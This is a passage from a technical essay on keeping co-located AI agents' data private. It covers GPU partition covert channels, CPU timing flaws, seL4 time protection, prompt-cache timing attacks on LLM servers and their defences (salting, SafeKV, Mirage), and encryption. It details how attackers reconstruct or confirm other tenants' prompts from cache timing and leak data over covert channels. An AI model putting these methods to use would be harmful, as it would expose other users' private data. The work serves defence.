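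*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that MIG, NVIDIA's strictest way of dividing a GPU, leaves the counters shared between partitions, and used them to send data from one partition to another. The sender reads enough memory to evict the receiver's counter when it wants to send a 1, and stays idle to send a 0. The receiver works out the bit by checking whether its own page moves on schedule. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors. Using two groups of counters raised the rate to 15,500 bits per second, with about 5% errors.

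Both programs ran in ordinary containers without administrator rights, each with its own MIG partition. The researchers needed a modified driver to work out the undocumented layout of the counters, but the attack itself doesn't use one. It was wrong to assume that partitions with separate memory and processing units share nothing else.

The partitions also share the driver, and a second channel exploited this by making the driver slower to move the receiver's pages. It reached 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but succeeded in only about half of the runs. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite earlier work on leaks through MIG, which showed that partitions share a cache of address translations and that some information crosses between their separate data caches.

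Errors slow a covert channel down less than one might expect. The standard model is the binary symmetric channel, in which each bit flips independently with probability p. Its capacity, the highest rate at which suitable coding can deliver data reliably, is a fraction 1 − H(p) of the raw rate, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For p = 0.015, H is 0.091 + 0.021 = 0.112, so about 89% of the raw rate remains, or roughly 7,500 bits per second. This figure is approximate because the measured error rate also counts lost and extra bits.

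At that rate, a 256-bit key takes about 0.03 seconds to send, and a megabyte takes under 20 minutes. An intruder would send A's 10,000-token context as text (about 40 KB), which would take less than a minute, rather than as a 3.3 GB KV cache, which would take about 40 days.

Adding noise is a weak defence. If the operator disturbed the counters enough to make 11% of the bits arrive wrong, the channel could still carry data at half its raw rate. Its capacity reaches zero only when 50% of the bits are wrong, which makes the received bits no better than random guesses.

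### Willing senders and unwilling victims

Malicious code inside A can read the secret directly, then send it using signals that are easy to tell apart, synchronize with the receiver, and add error correction. A spy on an unwilling victim gets only the traces that the victim's ordinary work leaves, and has to learn from examples what they mean. Much of the data A holds hardly affects those traces. For example, processing a letter about a kidney test uses the hardware in almost the same way as processing an equally long letter about a lung scan.

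In the GH200 experiments, a spy that timed the driver for 48 seconds could tell which of 20 language models another partition was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Identifying one model out of 20 yields at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, or 0.09 bits per second. The covert channel carried about 80,000 times as many bits per second.

The spy could also estimate the total number of tokens in a model's prompt and answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. This test used 20 prompts and one small model, Gemma 3 1B, which handled one request at a time. The running time grew steadily with the number of tokens, so the spy only had to find where the run ended. The signal would probably be harder to read on a busy server that processes many customers' requests together. The clinic would be more exposed if it rented a MIG partition for its own small model and B's owner rented the one next to it.

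NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue. It said that the side-channel leakage is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, the connection that carries the moved pages. The researchers answer that their attack doesn't need the victim and the attacker to share that connection. They add that on servers with several GH200 modules, tenants can still delay each other through the driver.

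NVIDIA is right that a token count is coarse, but its reply, as the researchers report it, doesn't address the covert channel, which can carry any data that malicious code in A can read. The reply also fits poorly with how NVIDIA advertises MIG, since it presents the separation between partitions as complete. The practical risk depends on whether operators rent partitions of one GH200 to unrelated customers. The researchers tested nodes from a research cloud and a commercial one, and did not spy on real customers.

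Some programs unintentionally leak a great deal. Ge and colleagues reproduced an attack on an old version of the encryption program GnuPG, whose cache use depended on the bits of its secret key. A spy program on another core could see long intervals for ones and short intervals for zeros. Cryptographers now try to write code whose timing does not depend on the key. This is much harder for a language model, because longer answers take more steps, and making every answer take as long as the longest would waste most of the GPU's time.

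### Separate GPUs, one memory controller

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the shared counters, but the GPUs may still send their traffic through one memory controller, the unit that serves requests to main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a spy program on one GPU time reads of its own data in main memory while a victim used another GPU. The victim's traffic, at a steady 4 GB per second, had little effect on the spy's reads when it kept reusing a small area of memory, but slowed them by about 80 nanoseconds when it covered many pages.

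The likely cause is the IOMMU, which confines each GPU to its assigned memory. When a victim accesses more pages than the IOMMU's translation cache can cover, the IOMMU has to fetch page-table entries from main memory. Those fetches compete with the spy's reads, which helps reveal how the victim uses its memory. The signal disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off and returned when they turned it back on. Operators can't safely leave it off, because its page tables also keep the victim's memory private.

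A willing sender could transmit 20 bits per second over this channel, enough to send a 256-bit key in 13 seconds. A spy could rank a model's answers by length almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99). It could also tell whether the model had refused a request, with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%), but only if the model's refusals are shorter than its other answers.

These results depend on the victim writing steadily to main memory, as a model does when part of it doesn't fit on the GPU. The full attack failed on about a third of newly started victims. A common production setup, vLLM with LMCache, sent its data in bursts and leaked too little to detect. A and B's model server may well be safe for this reason, though nobody designed the bursts as protection.

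In 2018, Ge and colleagues wrote that spying on an unwilling victim through the memory bus was probably infeasible, and they left the bus out of their defences. Song and colleagues' work still weakens that judgement, because their spy relies on very similar competition for main memory.

### The AMD Turin flaws

In November 2026 Google Cloud warned customers about three flaws in Turin, AMD's fifth generation of EPYC server processors. All three are Transient Scheduler Attacks, which AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) describes as ways to infer data from how long instructions take under particular conditions. A processor starts on later instructions before earlier ones finish. If something delays a read that should have been quick, the processor may briefly pass invalid data to the instructions waiting for that read. It then discards their results,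 but the invalid data may already have affected how long they took.

According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), Google has already added protections between virtual machines, and between them and the host. Within a virtual machine, an attacker running code on the same core may still be able to infer data from other programs or the kernel. For the clinic, the danger is that a malicious library in A's virtual machine might infer the database credential from A's control program. B, in its own virtual machine, should not be able to do this if Google's protections work.

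Customers have to install a fix from the maker of their operating system, then stop the virtual machine and start it again. Restarting only the operating system inside it is not enough, because the kernel needs updated information about the processor before it can turn the protection on. This is awkward for an agent whose owner keeps its machine running for weeks to preserve what is in memory. Google gave no way to tell when a machine has received the updated information. On November 12, Debian had a fix for the newest flaw only in its unstable version.

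Google rates the problem as medium severity, and AMD says the attacks are complex and need local access. Neither reported that attackers had used them. The length of time the exposure went unrecognised is more worrying. When AMD disclosed two of the flaws in July 2025, it said that its Zen 5 processors, which include Turin, were not vulnerable. The Xen Project, which maintains a hypervisor, told its users that year that only the two previous designs were believed to be at risk. AMD has since corrected its statement, but customers who chose Turin partly because of the original statement had no realistic way to check it. *SKYFALL* describes a related attack that reaches into encrypted virtual machines.

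### Partition, flush, pad or stop sharing

An operator can divide a shared piece of hardware so that each customer has a fixed portion, or clear it between customers' turns. The time clearing takes can vary, so the operator may also have to pad it to a fixed length. The remaining option is not to share the hardware.

A kernel can divide many caches without special hardware through page colouring, which means choosing which frames of memory each program gets. The address of a piece of data determines where in the cache it can go, so frames fall into groups, called colours, and frames of different colours never use the same part of the cache. A cache of size S with w slots in each position has S/(wP) colours for pages of size P. The second-level cache in the Intel chip that Ge and colleagues tested holds 256 KB with eight slots in each position, so with 4 KB pages it has 256/(8 × 4) = 8 colours.

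In a simple cache of this kind, a frame's colour is the remainder after dividing its number by 8. A's frame 71 has colour 7 and B's frame 305 has colour 1. If the hypervisor gives A colours 4 to 7 and B colours 0 to 3, neither can push the other's data out of this cache.

The same formula gives the core's smallest data cache 32/(8 × 4) = 1 colour, so the kernel has to flush it instead. Operators often give virtual machines 2 MB pages to speed up address translation, and with pages that large even the chip's 8 MB third-level cache has fewer than one colour. Colouring also rules out letting A and B share read-only pages, because B could time its own reads to learn which of those pages A had just used. An operator who starts several customers' machines from one saved copy would therefore save less memory.

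Ge and colleagues measured these costs on an Intel desktop chip from 2013, with programs taking turns of 10 milliseconds.

| Defence | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Flush the small caches in the core | Up to 27 microseconds per switch, about 0.3% of a turn |
| Flush every cache | Up to 520 microseconds per switch, about 5% of a turn |
| Give a program half of the coloured caches | Under 2% for most test programs, 4.8% for a demanding one |
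| Pad each switch to a fixed length | About 0.7% more |

Some programs even ran slightly faster with a divided cache, because other programs could no longer push out their data. The figures come from an old, small chip, so they are only a rough guide to a modern server. They suggest that dividing large caches and flushing small ones adds an acceptable overhead, while flushing every cache adds a large one.

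None of this helps with the GH200 counters on existing chips. The partitions run at the same time, so there is no time to flush between them. Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each partition its own counters (36 each if there are seven partitions) and separating the driver's work by partition. NVIDIA would have to build the separate counters into the hardware.

Not sharing hardware is the most dependable option, but it leaves capacity idle. Cloud providers can avoid the worst exposure by never letting two customers run on one core at the same time. For the channel between GPUs, Song and colleagues found that a victim changed the spy's read time by hundreds of nanoseconds when both were behind the same memory controller, but by less than one nanosecond when they were behind different ones. A server with two processors usually has separate controllers, so the operator may only need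 to place A and B behind different ones. Putting them on separate hosts isolates them further but costs more.

### Time protection in seL4

Ge and colleagues combined colouring, flushing and padding in an experimental version of seL4 and called the result time protection, by analogy with memory protection. The kernel applies it to every program, whether or not the program cooperates. This matters for confinement because malicious code inside A would not hide its own signals.

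Dividing the programs' memory was not enough, because they still shared the kernel. In one test, a sender signalled by choosing which requests to make to the kernel, and a receiver watched which parts of the cache the kernel's code then occupied. This carried 395 bits per second even though the two programs' own memory had different colours. Giving each program a separate copy of the kernel, in memory of that program's colours, cut the leak to about 0.3 bits per second.

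When A's turn ends, the kernel blocks A's interrupts, which are signals from devices that make the core pause its current work. Otherwise A could set a timer to go off during B's turn and send a bit by cutting that turn short. The kernel then switches to B's copy of the kernel and flushes the caches and predictors inside the core. The copies must still share a little data, and the kernel loads all of it into the cache so that the time needed to access it doesn't depend on what A did.

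Finally, the kernel waits to start B until at least a fixed padding time after the end of A's allotted turn, a rule given in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019). Without this wait, A could send a message through the length of the flush, which takes longer when A has changed more of the data in the cache. The system's designer must set the padding long enough to cover the slowest possible flush. On the Intel chip, Ge and colleagues used 58.8 microseconds.

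Their tests showed large reductions in leakage, but some leaks remained. Leakage through the smallest data cache fell from about 4 bits per use to less than a thousandth of a bit. Leakage through the second-level cache fell from 2.7 bits to 0.05, which is still measurable. The remaining leak probably came from the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need next. It keeps a record of past accesses, and the kernel had no instruction to erase that record. Switching the prefetcher off cut the leak to 0.006 bits.

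So time protection needs hardware that lets software divide or reset, in a fixed time, every piece of state that affects speed. The Intel and Arm chips that Ge and colleagues tested did not allow this. Buckley and colleagues describe an instruction called fence.t, which Wistoff and others added to an open-source RISC-V processor. It resets all such state inside the core and waits for a set minimum time. It closed every known channel of this kind on that processor, took 0.4% more silicon and was no slower than flushing the data cache alone. Since it adds so little silicon and delay, the main obstacle seems to be persuading the makers of server chips to include it.

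### Proving that time does not leak

seL4's developers once thought that proving the absence of timing channels was infeasible. An exact proof would have to predict every memory access in order, but chip makers deliberately leave those details open so that they can improve their designs. Buckley and colleagues avoid the problem by listing every address that A's turn might touch, including some that it probably won't. If the whole list lies within A's portion of the memory and caches, then no order of accesses can affect B's portion, and the proof doesn't need to know which order the chip chose.

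Buckley and colleagues also had to deal with a gap between specifications and code. If a specification says that a function may return any integer, code that returns a secret integer meets the specification but leaks the secret. Earlier seL4 proofs closed this gap by specifying exactly what an observer could see. That is impossible for details the chip maker leaves open, so they had to ensure that the list of addresses stayed valid from the specification down to the code.

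By 2023 they had proved that a system keeps its timing private if it stays within its lists and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. They had not finished connecting this result to the seL4 proofs, which are well over a million lines long. The result covers a single core whose programs never communicate, but A and B's server has many cores running at once, and A has to send messages to the clinic's database and the booking agent. The proof also doesn't cover memory controllers or GPUs.

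The hardware's promised timing behavior needs a proof too, since AMD's correction shows that a chip maker can be wrong about its own product. *Granite* (2026) builds timing proofs for individual circuit modules and combines them into a guarantee about the processor's instructions, which proofs about software can then use.

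## One model server for many agents: the prompt cache

Only the model server's rules keep A's KV cache apart from B's. By default, two widely used open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang, let one tenant's request reuse results computed for another's if both prompts begin with the same text. This avoids a lot of repeated computation, but it also lets one tenant find out what another has sent.

### How the server finds a match

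An agent resends its whole context at every step, and many requests to the same application begin with the same instructions. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, reusing the computation for this repeated text can cut the wait for the first token by up to 80% and the cost of input by up to 90%.

vLLM divides each prompt into blocks, by default of 16 tokens, and stores the keys and values for each full block together. With the Llama-2-70B layout used earlier, a block takes 16 × 327,680 bytes, or about 5.2 MB. To find blocks quickly, the server labels each one with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, writes the labels as

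h₀ = H(tokens 0 to B − 1)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens jB to (j + 1)B − 1)

where H is the hash function and B is the number of tokens in a block. Each label depends on the one before it, so it identifies the whole text up to that point. This is necessary because a token's keys and values depend on every earlier token, and a stored block is only correct for a prompt with exactly the same beginning.

When a prompt arrives, the server computes the label of each block in order and looks it up until it reaches one that isn't in the cache. It reuses the blocks before that point, runs the model on the rest of the prompt, and stores the new full blocks for later requests. When GPU memory fills up, the server typically discards the blocks that have gone unused longest.

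If two prompts first differ at token 1,990, they share the first 124 blocks of 16 tokens each. If they differ at token 5, they share none, even if thousands of later tokens are identical. SGLang instead keeps prompts in a tree and can match them token by token. With either method, a match depends only on the text, not on who sent it.

### What a fast answer reveals

Addagada timed vLLM running a 7-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A100. With a 2,119-token prefix, the first token took 149.6 ms when the server had to process the prefix and 32.8 ms when it had the results cached. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 ms. A different server program on an Apple M4 chip took 1,861 and 173 ms with 781 tokens, so the gap comes from prefix reuse and isn't specific to vLLM.

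B's owner can measure this gap with an ordinary account. A fast answer to a prompt that B has never sent means that someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same opening. This breaks the assumption that a shared server's response times carry no information about other customers' text, even though B never reads A's cache and every memory protection works as intended.

### Reconstructing, identifying and confirming

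Researchers published three attacks of this kind in 2024 and 2025, called EarlyBird, InputSnatch and PromptPeek. Each needed only normal access to a server that shared its cache. Their success rates are hard to compare because the attacks had different goals.

EarlyBird reconstructed unknown text one token at a time. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an average success rate of 89%, at about 113 requests per token. InputSnatch started from a known template and recovered the parts that varied. In a medical test, it extracted 62% of those parts exactly, according to *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026).

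PromptPeek probably rebuilds the victim's prompt token by token, as Abu Bakar describes. Addagada classes it instead as identification, in which the attacker picks the prompt from a list of known candidates. But Chu and colleagues report that it takes 148 to 306 requests per token, a measure that only makes sense for reconstruction.

The number of guesses an attacker needs depends heavily on the goal. Suppose an attacker knows nothing about a block of 16 tokens, and the model's vocabulary has 152,000 tokens. A guess matches only if all 16 tokens are correct, so there are 152,000^16, or about 10^83, candidates, which is too many to try. EarlyBird relied on a cache that matched single tokens, and vLLM 0.26.0 no longer allows blocks that small.

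With token-by-token matching, the attacker can confirm each token before guessing the next, so the guesses needed for each token add instead of multiplying. Sixteen tokens take at most 16 × 152,000, or about 2.4 million, guesses. An attacker who tries likely words first needs far fewer.

Large blocks give much less protection to prompts that follow a template. If A's requests differ only in an eight-digit patient number, an attacker who knows the template has only 10^8 numbers to try. An attacker who already suspects a particular number can check it with one request. For example, B's owner might know a neighbour's patient number and want to find out whether the clinic has written to that person lately. A fast answer would suggest that it has, but wouldn't reveal what the letter says.

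That one answer may be hard to interpret, though. The 117 ms gap in Addagada's test is between a fully cached prefix and one the server processes from scratch. The template's opening is probably in the cache already, so a correct patient number saves only the work from that number onward. At 117 ms for 132 blocks, each additional cached block saves about 0.9 ms. The time difference is much larger if a long known text follows the number, because the chained labels make all of that text match or miss together.

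### How much a busy server hides

Abu Bakar measured how much other customers' traffic weakens the signal on a vLLM server with real users. Signal strength was the average difference in time between uncached and cached requests, divided by the typical spread of the times. It fell from 0.78 with no added traffic to 0.21 with two extra streams of requests. Adding more streams had no further detectable effect.

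In a longer experiment with no added traffic, the uncached request was the slower of a pair 69.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure fell to 52.5% when added requests overlapped about 61% of the measurement, then rose to 58.4% when they overlapped nearly all of it. Abu Bakar suggests that on-and-off traffic obscures the signal more than constant traffic because the two requests in a pair are more likely to run under different conditions.

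An attacker can repeat the test and take the majority result. If each of nine independent tries is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(9, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 5 to 9.

This gives 89.5% with no added traffic, 56.2% at the worst point for the attacker and 69.9% near full overlap. At the worst point, the attacker would need roughly 1,100 tries to be right 95% of the time. Real attackers can't repeat a test so freely, because the server stores the attacker's own guess after the first try, and the next try finds a match whether or not A ever sent that text. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that this effect alone made one repeated-guess attack no more accurate than chance.

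Abu Bakar warns against treating traffic as a defence, because the operator doesn't control it and an attacker can wait until it is low. The drop also appeared on a vLLM server spread over two GPUs, but two trials with SGLang were inconclusive. Success rates from a quiet test server therefore probably overstate the danger on a busy one, at least for vLLM.

### Salting the hash chain

The most direct remedy is to make a match depend on who is asking. Addagada's method gives each tenant p a secret value called a salt and includes it in the first hash. In slightly simplified form,

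σₚ = HMAC(K, p)

h₀ = H(σₚ, tokens 0 to B − 1)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a secret key K, known only to the operator, with the tenant's identity p to produce a salt that nobody else can predict. Each label depends on the one before it, so salting the first changes the whole chain. A and B therefore get different labels for identical text, so B's guesses never match A's blocks. vLLM has accepted salts since version 0.9, and computing one adds about 1.3 microseconds. The operator has to derive p from the customer's verified login, because a tenant who could pose as A would get A's salt.

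Addagada tested this defence only in simulation. The success rate of all three attacks fell from 100% to 0%, but Addagada acknowledges that both figures follow from how the simulation works. The case for salts therefore rests on the argument about hashes and on better evidence from Yan and Zhang, who later attacked salted caches on real SGLang servers without success. Clearing the cache after each session is a much weaker defence. In Addagada's simulation, 19.5% of PromptPeek attacks still succeeded against it.

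Salts have a cost, because the server must process and store common instructions separately for every tenant. Addagada proposes boundary salting to avoid most of this. The first k blocks hold text that everyone shares and have no salt. The salt enters at the next block,

hₖ = H(σₚ, hₖ₋₁, tokens of block k)

and the chain carries it through the rest of the prompt. With 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the server would process 8 blocks instead of 133. Addagada estimates that the first token would come after 41.2 ms, which keeps 93% of the time that full sharing saves. With 1,500 shared tokens the figure is about 63%. Both are calculations from the earlier timings, and vLLM doesn't yet offer the option.

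Boundary salting protects only the text after the boundary, so a patient number that the operator leaves before it has no protection. Addagada argues that attackers learn nothing from an unsalted shared opening, because everyone's prompts match there anyway. This is true of text that every tenant uses, but Addagada also notes that an application's instructions can be trade secrets, and a customer who doesn't have them could test guesses about them if they were unsalted. The clinic's own instructions therefore belong after the boundary.

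### Selective sharing and delayed answers

Chu and colleagues' SafeKV shares only text that it classifies as harmless. Every new block starts as private to the user who sent it. In the background, SafeKV checks each block with pattern rules for things like phone numbers, then with a small language model, and finally with the main model for the fewer than 8% of requests that remain unclear. Blocks that pass become available to everyone.

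Separate caches lengthened the wait for the first token by 50% on a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters and by 118% on DeepSeek-R1, compared with sharing everything. SafeKV reduced these increases to 12% and 34%. On average, attackers could not reliably distinguish stored from new text in over 94% of the time windows tested, though the remaining few percent may be too many for a clinic.

SafeKV depends on recognising sensitive text. Its small model was about 97% accurate on simple examples but only about 50% accurate on longer prompts where the context mattered. The strongest main models exceeded 90% on those longer prompts. SafeKV also checks mainly for personal data, so the operator would have to add rules for B's source code, which may be confidential even if it contains no personal data.

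As a backstop, SafeKV tracks the number of different users of a block divided by its total number of uses, and makes the block private again if this ratio looks suspicious. In one passage, Chu and colleagues describe the trigger as a rise in the ratio for a block that previously had a single user, but in another they describe it as a ratio that stays low. An attacker with many accounts would raise the ratio, while one who kept probing from a single account would lower it, so an operator would need to know which trigger is in use.

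Mirage, which Yan and Zhang published in November 2026, shares everything and hides the timing instead. It counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening. Once the user exceeds a limit, Mirage still answers from the cache but delays the answer to make it look like a fresh computation. If the first token is ready after time t and a fresh computation would take τ, Mirage delays every token by

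Δ = max(0, τ − t).

It sets τ above the time taken by 97% of recent uncached requests of that length. Delaying only the first token would not be enough, because the later tokens would pile up behind it and arrive in a burst that reveals the cache hit.

Yan and Zhang compared the defences on SGLang with Llama-3-8B. They included OptiLeak, a 2026 attack that uses the order in which the server returns several answers. Mirage counters it by releasing the answers in random order. The last column gives the wait for the first token when 64 tenants shared one sensitive opening on a server near capacity.

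| Defence | EarlyBird success | InputSnatch success | OptiLeak success | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% | 542 ms |
| Separate cache per tenant | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1,858 ms |
| Salts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| SafeKV | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1,777 ms |
| Mirage | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 611 ms |

The speed test favors Mirage because SafeKV keeps sensitive prompt openings private, so the server has to process them again for each tenant. Neither system adds much delay on harmless public text.

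Mirage's main weakness is that by default it doesn't delay the first guess. One guess is enough to confirm a suspected patient number, although Yan and Zhang argue that it is very unlikely to recover a secret with many possible values. The operator can delay the first guess too, but in their tests an ordinary sensitive request then took 417 ms instead of 150 ms. The limits also apply to each user separately, so an attacker with fifty verified accounts gets fifty undelayed guesses.

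Yan and Zhang tested these per-user limits only in simulation. With one limit for everybody, Mirage delayed 93% of legitimate requests by about 60 ms each in a stress test. An attacker could also wait several minutes between guesses for the count to fade. Yan and Zhang expect the server to have discarded the victim's text by then, but that is doubtful if the operator keeps cached text for hours.

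Delayed answers still leak a little information. If each guess reveals at most C bits, recovering a secret of H bits takes at least H/C guesses. A random eight-digit number contains log₂ 10^8 ≈ 26.6 bits. Yan and Zhang estimate C at about 0.06 (2 × 0.53 − 1) from a classifier that scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so an attacker would need at least 440 guesses. However, a classifier that used the timing of every token scored up to 0.63 on their largest model, which raises C to 0.26 and lowers the minimum to about 100 guesses.

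For the clinic, salts are better because they remove the signal whatever the attacker does. Mirage makes more sense when many users legitimately share long, sensitive text and a confirmed guess would do little harm.

### What commercial services do

Most of the big commercial services keep customers' caches separate. OpenAI says it doesn't share prompt caches between organisations. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes the same rule, which applies even to identical prompts. If A and B use such a service through their own accounts, B can't probe A's prompts in this way, as long as the service does keep the caches separate. A customer can roughly check this by sending the same long prompt from two accounts and comparing the response times.

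These rules protect the organisation that holds the account, which may not be the one whose data is in the prompt. Suppose a software company drafts letters for 200 clinics through a single account. By default, all 200 clinics share one cache. OpenAI lets the company give each clinic its own cache key and recommends this partly to prevent such probing, but does not require it.

Anthropic separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an account, on its own platform and some others. It says caches on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud are separated only by organisation. Google Cloud says caches for Claude models are separated by project, a narrower boundary, but its page on this lists only older models. The company should assume the wider boundary unless its own tests show otherwise.

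Within one account, an attacker may not need to measure time. OpenAI and Anthropic include in each reply the number of tokens that came from the cache, so that customers can check their bills. If the company's application passes that number on to its users, they can see a match directly, without the noise that a busy server adds to timing measurements.

Services also keep caches for longer than before. OpenAI offers a minimum cache lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours on its newer models, and Microsoft keeps prefixes for up to 24 hours on some of the OpenAI models it hosts. Traces of a letter processed in the morning could still be detectable that evening. An operator that runs vLLM or SGLang itself gets none of these separations automatically and has to set up salts or separate caches.

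### Caches that match by meaning

Some applications put a semantic cache in front of the model. It converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning, and looks for an earlier question whose embedding is similar enough. If it finds one, it returns the stored answer without running the model.

Salts don't protect a semantic cache. They protect a prefix cache because any change to the input produces a different hash, so the labels no longer match. A semantic cache matches questions by similarity, and, as Addagada explains, giving two tenants different salts doesn't make their questions less similar. The operator has to give each tenant a separate index, so that each search covers only that tenant's questions.

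Yan and Zhang tested a shared semantic cache with questions on 40 medical topics. A match skips the entire model run, which saved 70 to 450 ms. Attackers could tell 99% of the time whether someone had asked about a given topic, and they picked the right topic out of 40 in 54% to 62% of trials. A version of Mirage that counts distinct topics reduced both success rates to about the level of guessing.

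Adding delays doesn't fix a more serious problem, which is that a semantic cache returns the stored answer itself. If the clinic shared a cache with other customers, one of them could receive the patient's letter by asking a question similar enough to the doctor's. Separate indexes prevent both this and the timing leak.

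## Encryption, and the problem of who holds the key

Salts and page tables protect A's data only while the operator's software enforces them. Encryption also protects the data from someone who bypasses that software, such as a thief who steals one of the server's disks. But it means guarding a short key instead of a lot of data, and that key has to be on the server whenever A is working.

### One key for each agent

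When the clinic sets up A, it creates a data key, a random 256-bit number. A's software uses this key to encrypt its long-term store, saved contexts and backups. B has a different data key. A separate key service, usually built on tamper-resistant machines, holds a master key that never leaves it. The service encrypts A's data key under the master key, and A keeps this "wrapped" copy on disk next to the data. When A starts, it sends the wrapped key to the service with proof of its identity and gets the data key back. If B sends A's wrapped key, the service refuses to decrypt it.

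Wrapping makes the master key easy to change, because the service only has to rewrap 32 bytes and the data stays as it is. It also gives the clinic a log of every request to unwrap A's key.

Encryption alone doesn't stop anyone from changing the data. Many ciphers combine the text with a stream of random-looking bits, so flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted text. In ASCII, "1" and "9" differ by a single bit. An intruder who knows where a dose is stored in a file could turn 10 mg into 90 mg without the key.

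Authenticated encryption lets agent A detect altered records by adding a tag, typically 128 bits long, that depends on the key and on every bit of the data. An intruder who changes the data has almost no chance of producing the matching tag, so A rejects the record. The tag should also cover the record's name, or the intruder could swap two patients' files undetected. An old copy still has a valid tag, so the intruder could replace a patient's current allergy list with last year's. To detect that, A has to check a version number stored somewhere the intruder can't reset it, perhaps at the clinic.

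The most common encryption method, AES-GCM, needs a new number for every encryption under the same key and fails badly if one repeats. Two copies of one virtual machine could cause a repeat by generating the same random numbers. An intruder could then combine the two encrypted texts to cancel out the random-looking stream that hides their contents, and might also be able to forge the tags used to detect tampering.

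Encryption also lets the clinic erase data it can't locate, such as old backups, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. The backups also contain wrapped copies of the data key, so the service has to destroy the master key that wraps them, and A therefore needs its own master key. If the whole agent uses one data key, the clinic can't erase a single patient's data this way. Destroying the key also doesn't erase decrypted text in memory or in the KV cache.

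### A stolen disk and a recorded message

Someone who steals the disk gets encrypted files, their sizes and dates, and an encrypted copy of the data key that can't be decrypted without the key service. Guessing the data key at a billion billion tries per second would take about 10^51 years on average.

Messages need a key that both ends know. A and the booking agent create one with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret over a line that others can read. They then protect the messages with authenticated encryption. Someone who intercepts the traffic still learns which computers communicated, when, and roughly how much they sent. This alone can be revealing if, say, the clinic contacts a cancer centre's booking service.

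This protection ends when the messages are decrypted. Operators often decrypt incoming traffic on a front-end machine that distributes requests, so the clinic should ask whether its messages travel unencrypted from there to A.

Both computers normally delete the shared key afterwards, so a thief who later steals the booking agent's long-term key can't open old recordings. But someone who learns to break the key agreement itself can still open them. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, a June 2026 order, warns that adversaries may collect data now and decrypt it once large quantum computers exist. This is a serious concern for patient records, because a diagnosis can stay sensitive for decades.

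### The host that runs the agent

To draft a letter, A has to decrypt the record on a machine that the operator controls. The operator's hypervisor can copy the data key once the service has returned it, copy the credential A uses to request the key, or read the decrypted record directly. Forough and colleagues point out that protections inside the application do not prevent this.

The clinic could run the key service in its own building, where it would see every request and could stop answering. This protects the stored data while A is shut down, but not during a session already in progress. Hiding the key in A's code or splitting it into pieces doesn't help much either, because A has to reassemble the key to use it.

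Researchers met this problem in the 1990s with mobile agents, programs that moved from one computer to another and took their state with them. Farmer, Guttman and Swarup warned in *Security for Mobile Agents* that an agent's state could change in harmful ways as it moved between hosts that were not equally trustworthy. An agent in a datacenter may stay on one server, but its owner doesn't control that machine either. Some researchers settled for detecting tampering by comparing an agent's state with what an honest host would have produced. This can reveal altered data, but it can't reveal that a host has copied the data, because copying leaves the agent's state unchanged.

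In *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (1998), Sander and Tschudin argued that a host can execute a program without being able to read what it computes. They were disputing the general belief that only tamper-resistant hardware could keep a mobile program's computation private. Many people also doubted that an agent could keep a secret such as a signing key, and Sander and Tschudin thought this was mistaken for the same reason. Processors that encrypt memory in use are the modern version of the hardware approach.

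They showed this for polynomials. Let E(a) be an encryption of a, and suppose the scheme lets anyone combine E(a) and E(b) into E(a + b). Anyone can then also multiply E(a) by a known whole number through repeated addition. An agent with the secret function 3x² + 2x carries only E(3) and E(2). A host whose input is x = 4 computes

16 · E(3) + 4 · E(2) = E(48 + 8) = E(56)

and returns the result, which only the agent's owner can decrypt. The host has run the function without learning its coefficients.

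Drafting a letter takes far more than evaluating polynomials. Two techniques can in principle carry out any computation on data that the host cannot read: secure multi-party computation, which dates from the 1980s, and fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first achieved in 2009.

### Splitting the data between servers

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) splits each number into random-looking shares and gives each server one of them. Suppose the clinic wants to add 37 and 25, and everyone works modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. The clinic splits 37 into 81 and 56, which add up to 137, and 25 into 60 and 65, which add up to 125.

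| | Share of 37 | Share of 25 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server X | 81 | 60 | 41 |
| Server Y | 56 | 65 | 21 |
| X and Y combined | 37 | 25 | 62 |

Each server adds its own shares, and the clinic adds the two totals, 41 and 21, to get 62. Server X's share of 81 reveals nothing about the secret, because Server Y's share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, and each would give a different secret.

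Multiplication is harder because it mixes shares from both servers. The usual solution starts with shares of two random numbers, u and v, and of their product w, none of which either server knows. To multiply a by b, the servers reveal d = a − u and e = b − v, which look random to them. They then use

ab = w + dv + eu + de,

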